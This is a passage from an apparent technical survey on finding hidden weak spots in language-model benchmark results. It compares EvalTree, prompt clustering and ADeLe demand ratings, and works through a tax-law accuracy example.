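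In several model families, the field varied more in larger models. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest that capabilities may improve unevenly as models grow. If this pattern continues, hidden groups could matter more in the strongest models, but the largest model tested had only 14 billion parameters. All 12 models were base models, not yet trained to follow instructions, which the researchers chose because their confidence covers a wider range. It is therefore unclear how large the gaps are in the chatbots people use.

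The method also needs far more data than the running example provides. The datasets had about 12,000 to 193,000 graded answers for each model. During training, each neighborhood needed a weight of at least 20 in a batch of 1,024 questions, or about 2% of the batch. With 1,000 graded answers, 2% is 20 questions, so a local estimate would be about as noisy as the direct estimate for one domain.

### EvalTree

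Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, group questions by the skills they require. Their method builds a tree in four steps:

1. A language model describes the skill that each question tests, without mentioning the question's specific content.
2. Another program converts each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. A clustering algorithm divides the questions into groups with similar skills, then divides each group again until every question is separate.
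4. A language model writes a description of each group, working upward from the smallest groups to the whole benchmark.

To find weaknesses, EvalTree starts at the top of its tree and tests whether accuracy in each group is significantly below a threshold the user sets. It reports a group only if accuracy is also significantly below the threshold in all of its subgroups that are large enough to test. For example, if a model is weak in algebra overall but good at basic operations, the search continues down to the part of algebra where the model is weak.

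The tree can reveal large differences within one subject that a single score would hide. On MATH, a set of competition math problems, GPT-4o mini was right 75.1% of the time when counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% of the time when using trigonometry to analyze geometric relationships.

Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with two other ways of describing weaknesses. One uses a language model to describe what distinguishes the questions a model got wrong, and the other sorts questions into a flat list of skills. On MATH and a set of real chatbot conversations, models scored lowest on new questions testing the weaknesses EvalTree identified. The researchers also created artificial results with ten known weaknesses, and those EvalTree identified usually matched them more closely than the other methods' did.

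The descriptions were also useful for training. Newly generated training problems aimed at the weaknesses of Llama 3.1 8B raised its accuracy on MATH 2.5 times as much as problems aimed at mathematics in general did.

EvalTree does not correct its tests for multiple comparisons. It requires that subgroups also fail, which removes some chance failures, but the share removed is unknown. Zeng and colleagues suggest allowing for multiple comparisons when choosing the threshold. A lower threshold reduces false reports, but the evaluator still doesn't know how many remain.

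This is fairly easy to fix because the tree depends only on the questions, not on which ones the model got wrong. The evaluator therefore knows all the possible groups before seeing any results and can apply a standard correction. Zeng and colleagues also placed new questions in the existing tree and found that accuracy in the groups reported as weak was generally below the threshold.

A written description can still mislead. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models in a group that EvalTree described as inclusive, ethical and strategic communication. Many requests in the group were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. GPT-4's low rank came from this preference, but someone who read only the description would have wrongly concluded that GPT-4 was weak at this kind of communication.

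### Clustering prompts when data are few

In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) infer groups from much smaller samples. They cluster prompts by meaning and assume that a model has the same chance of success on every prompt in a cluster. They try many possible cluster counts and give more weight to the counts that explain the model's results well. To estimate overall performance, they average the clusters' success rates, counting each cluster equally.

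Near-duplicate prompts should not be counted as independent evidence. Researchers found signs of clustering in all 15 sets of prompts they examined, including single MMLU subjects such as world history, so a named domain can contain several smaller groups of similar prompts.

They tested the method on two small models with four sets of prompts designed to expose security weaknesses, running each prompt 25 times. The method's predictions for held-out prompts had 4% to 73% less error than those of methods that ignored clusters. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

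The choice of groups can change which model looks safer. In one test, the simple success rates were 31% for attacks on Mamba and 21% for attacks on Pythia. After the clustering correction, they were 26% and 24%. When the researchers used groups labeled by people instead, the rates were 20% and 23%, which made Mamba look safer than Pythia.

Part of this change comes from counting each cluster equally, which measures something different from the average over prompts. A kind of attack that is much more common than the others in practice should have more weight.

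The intervals also need careful interpretation. For Mamba, the simple interval was 22% to 40%, while the clustered one was 24% to 28%. The clustered interval is surprisingly narrow, since counting fewer independent samples should widen an interval. This is probably because the method treats the clusters as a complete list and the repeated runs as independent evidence about each cluster. Its intervals therefore describe performance on these kinds of prompts and don't include the uncertainty about new kinds.

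Clustering questions by meaning is practical with little data because the evaluator can form the clusters before grading any answers. But a model may not be equally reliable on questions with similar meanings, as the comparison with unmodified internal states showed for calibration.

### Predicting success from a task's demands

Another approach is to describe what each question requires and predict from that whether a model will succeed. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADeLe, which rates questions on 18 demands. Eleven are abilities such as logical reasoning, five are areas of knowledge, and the other two are how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. Each rating runs from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. A separate score measures how hard the answer is to guess, and is low for multiple-choice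 questions.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. The researchers then tested 15 language models on these questions and, for each language model, trained a simple statistical model to predict success from the ratings. They compared this method with two predictors that use the question's text, one based on word meanings and the other a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B.

The table shows the AUROC of the predictions, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the accurate ones. To test predictions on a new task or benchmark, the researchers left all of its questions out of the training data.

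| Prediction based on | New questions, known tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word meanings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, demand ratings were no better than fine-tuned Llama at separating successes from failures. They did better on unfamiliar material, where the predictor based on word meanings became useless. Demand ratings were also better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of about 1 point on known tasks and 4 on new benchmarks, compared with 4 and 12 for fine-tuned Llama.

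The results on new benchmarks are the closest test of transfer to an unseen domain, and AUROC fell most there for models that reason before answering. It fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute the overall decline to benchmarks that require different combinations of demands, and to a shortage of questions hard enough to challenge the best models. Challenging current models, which are much stronger than o1, would require even harder questions.

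Microsoft reports that the method predicts success with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been 71% accurate.

Some of the predictive power comes from the format of the questions. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) tested this in the supplement to the *Nature* version of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Predictions based only on how unusual, long and guessable a question was had an AUROC of 0.74 on known tasks and 0.64 on new benchmarks. A single rating of general difficulty gave 0.73 on known tasks. The full set of demands adds a good deal of predictive power beyond format and difficulty, but these alone provide much of it.

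Knowledge of formal sciences, such as mathematics, was among the six most useful of the 19 features, while the other four areas of knowledge were among the eight least useful. This supports the view that subject is often a poor guide to failure. But relatively few of the benchmark questions depended heavily on social or everyday knowledge, so a different mix of questions could change the ranking.

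A good AUROC also doesn't guarantee a good estimate of accuracy in a domain. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) found that predictions can separate successes from failures well even when estimates of task difficulty are poor. And when ECE is 4 points over many benchmarks, the error on one of them can still be larger.

Demand ratings are safer to use as auxiliary information. The evaluator collects graded answers on public benchmarks once per model, uses them with the demand ratings to predict success on each new tax question, and checks the predictions for bias against the 20 graded tax answers. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* notes that large differences between prediction and result can reveal problems such as impossible tasks, faulty grading, and questions the model has seen before.

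### Choosing the groups

Discovered groups can match a model's failures more closely than subjects do, but how many graded answers they require depends on how the evaluator finds them. A miscalibration field uses the model's own errors to define its groups, so the evaluator needs fresh answers to confirm them. With 1,000 graded answers, the evaluator might use 500 to find the groups and 500 to test them. EvalTree's groups and ADeLe's ratings don't depend on the new model's errors, so an evaluator can fix them in advance and use every answer for testing.

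The groups also have to suit the decision. A miscalibration field can adjust a model's confidence automatically, without a description of the affected questions. But a firm deciding which work to give a model needs a description its staff can recognize, and they can't recognize a kind of work from a position in a list of 128 numbers.

With a small sample, it is probably best to keep the subjects and add a few properties that cut across them, chosen before testing. Adding ten yes-or-no properties to 50 subjects raises the number of tests from 50 to 60. Under the Bonferroni correction, the threshold for flagging a subject stays at 9 or fewer correct answers out of 20. If half the questions have a given property, the difference in accuracy between the two halves has a standard error of only about 2.5 points.

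The evaluator can then combine the two kinds of result. In the example at the start of this section, accuracy was 95% on short questions and 45% on multi-step ones. A firm whose tax questions are 60% multi-step should expect about 65% accuracy, not the 80% the model scored in tax law. This forecast assumes that extra steps reduce accuracy as much in tax law as elsewhere, so the firm should grade more multi-step tax questions before relying on the forecast.
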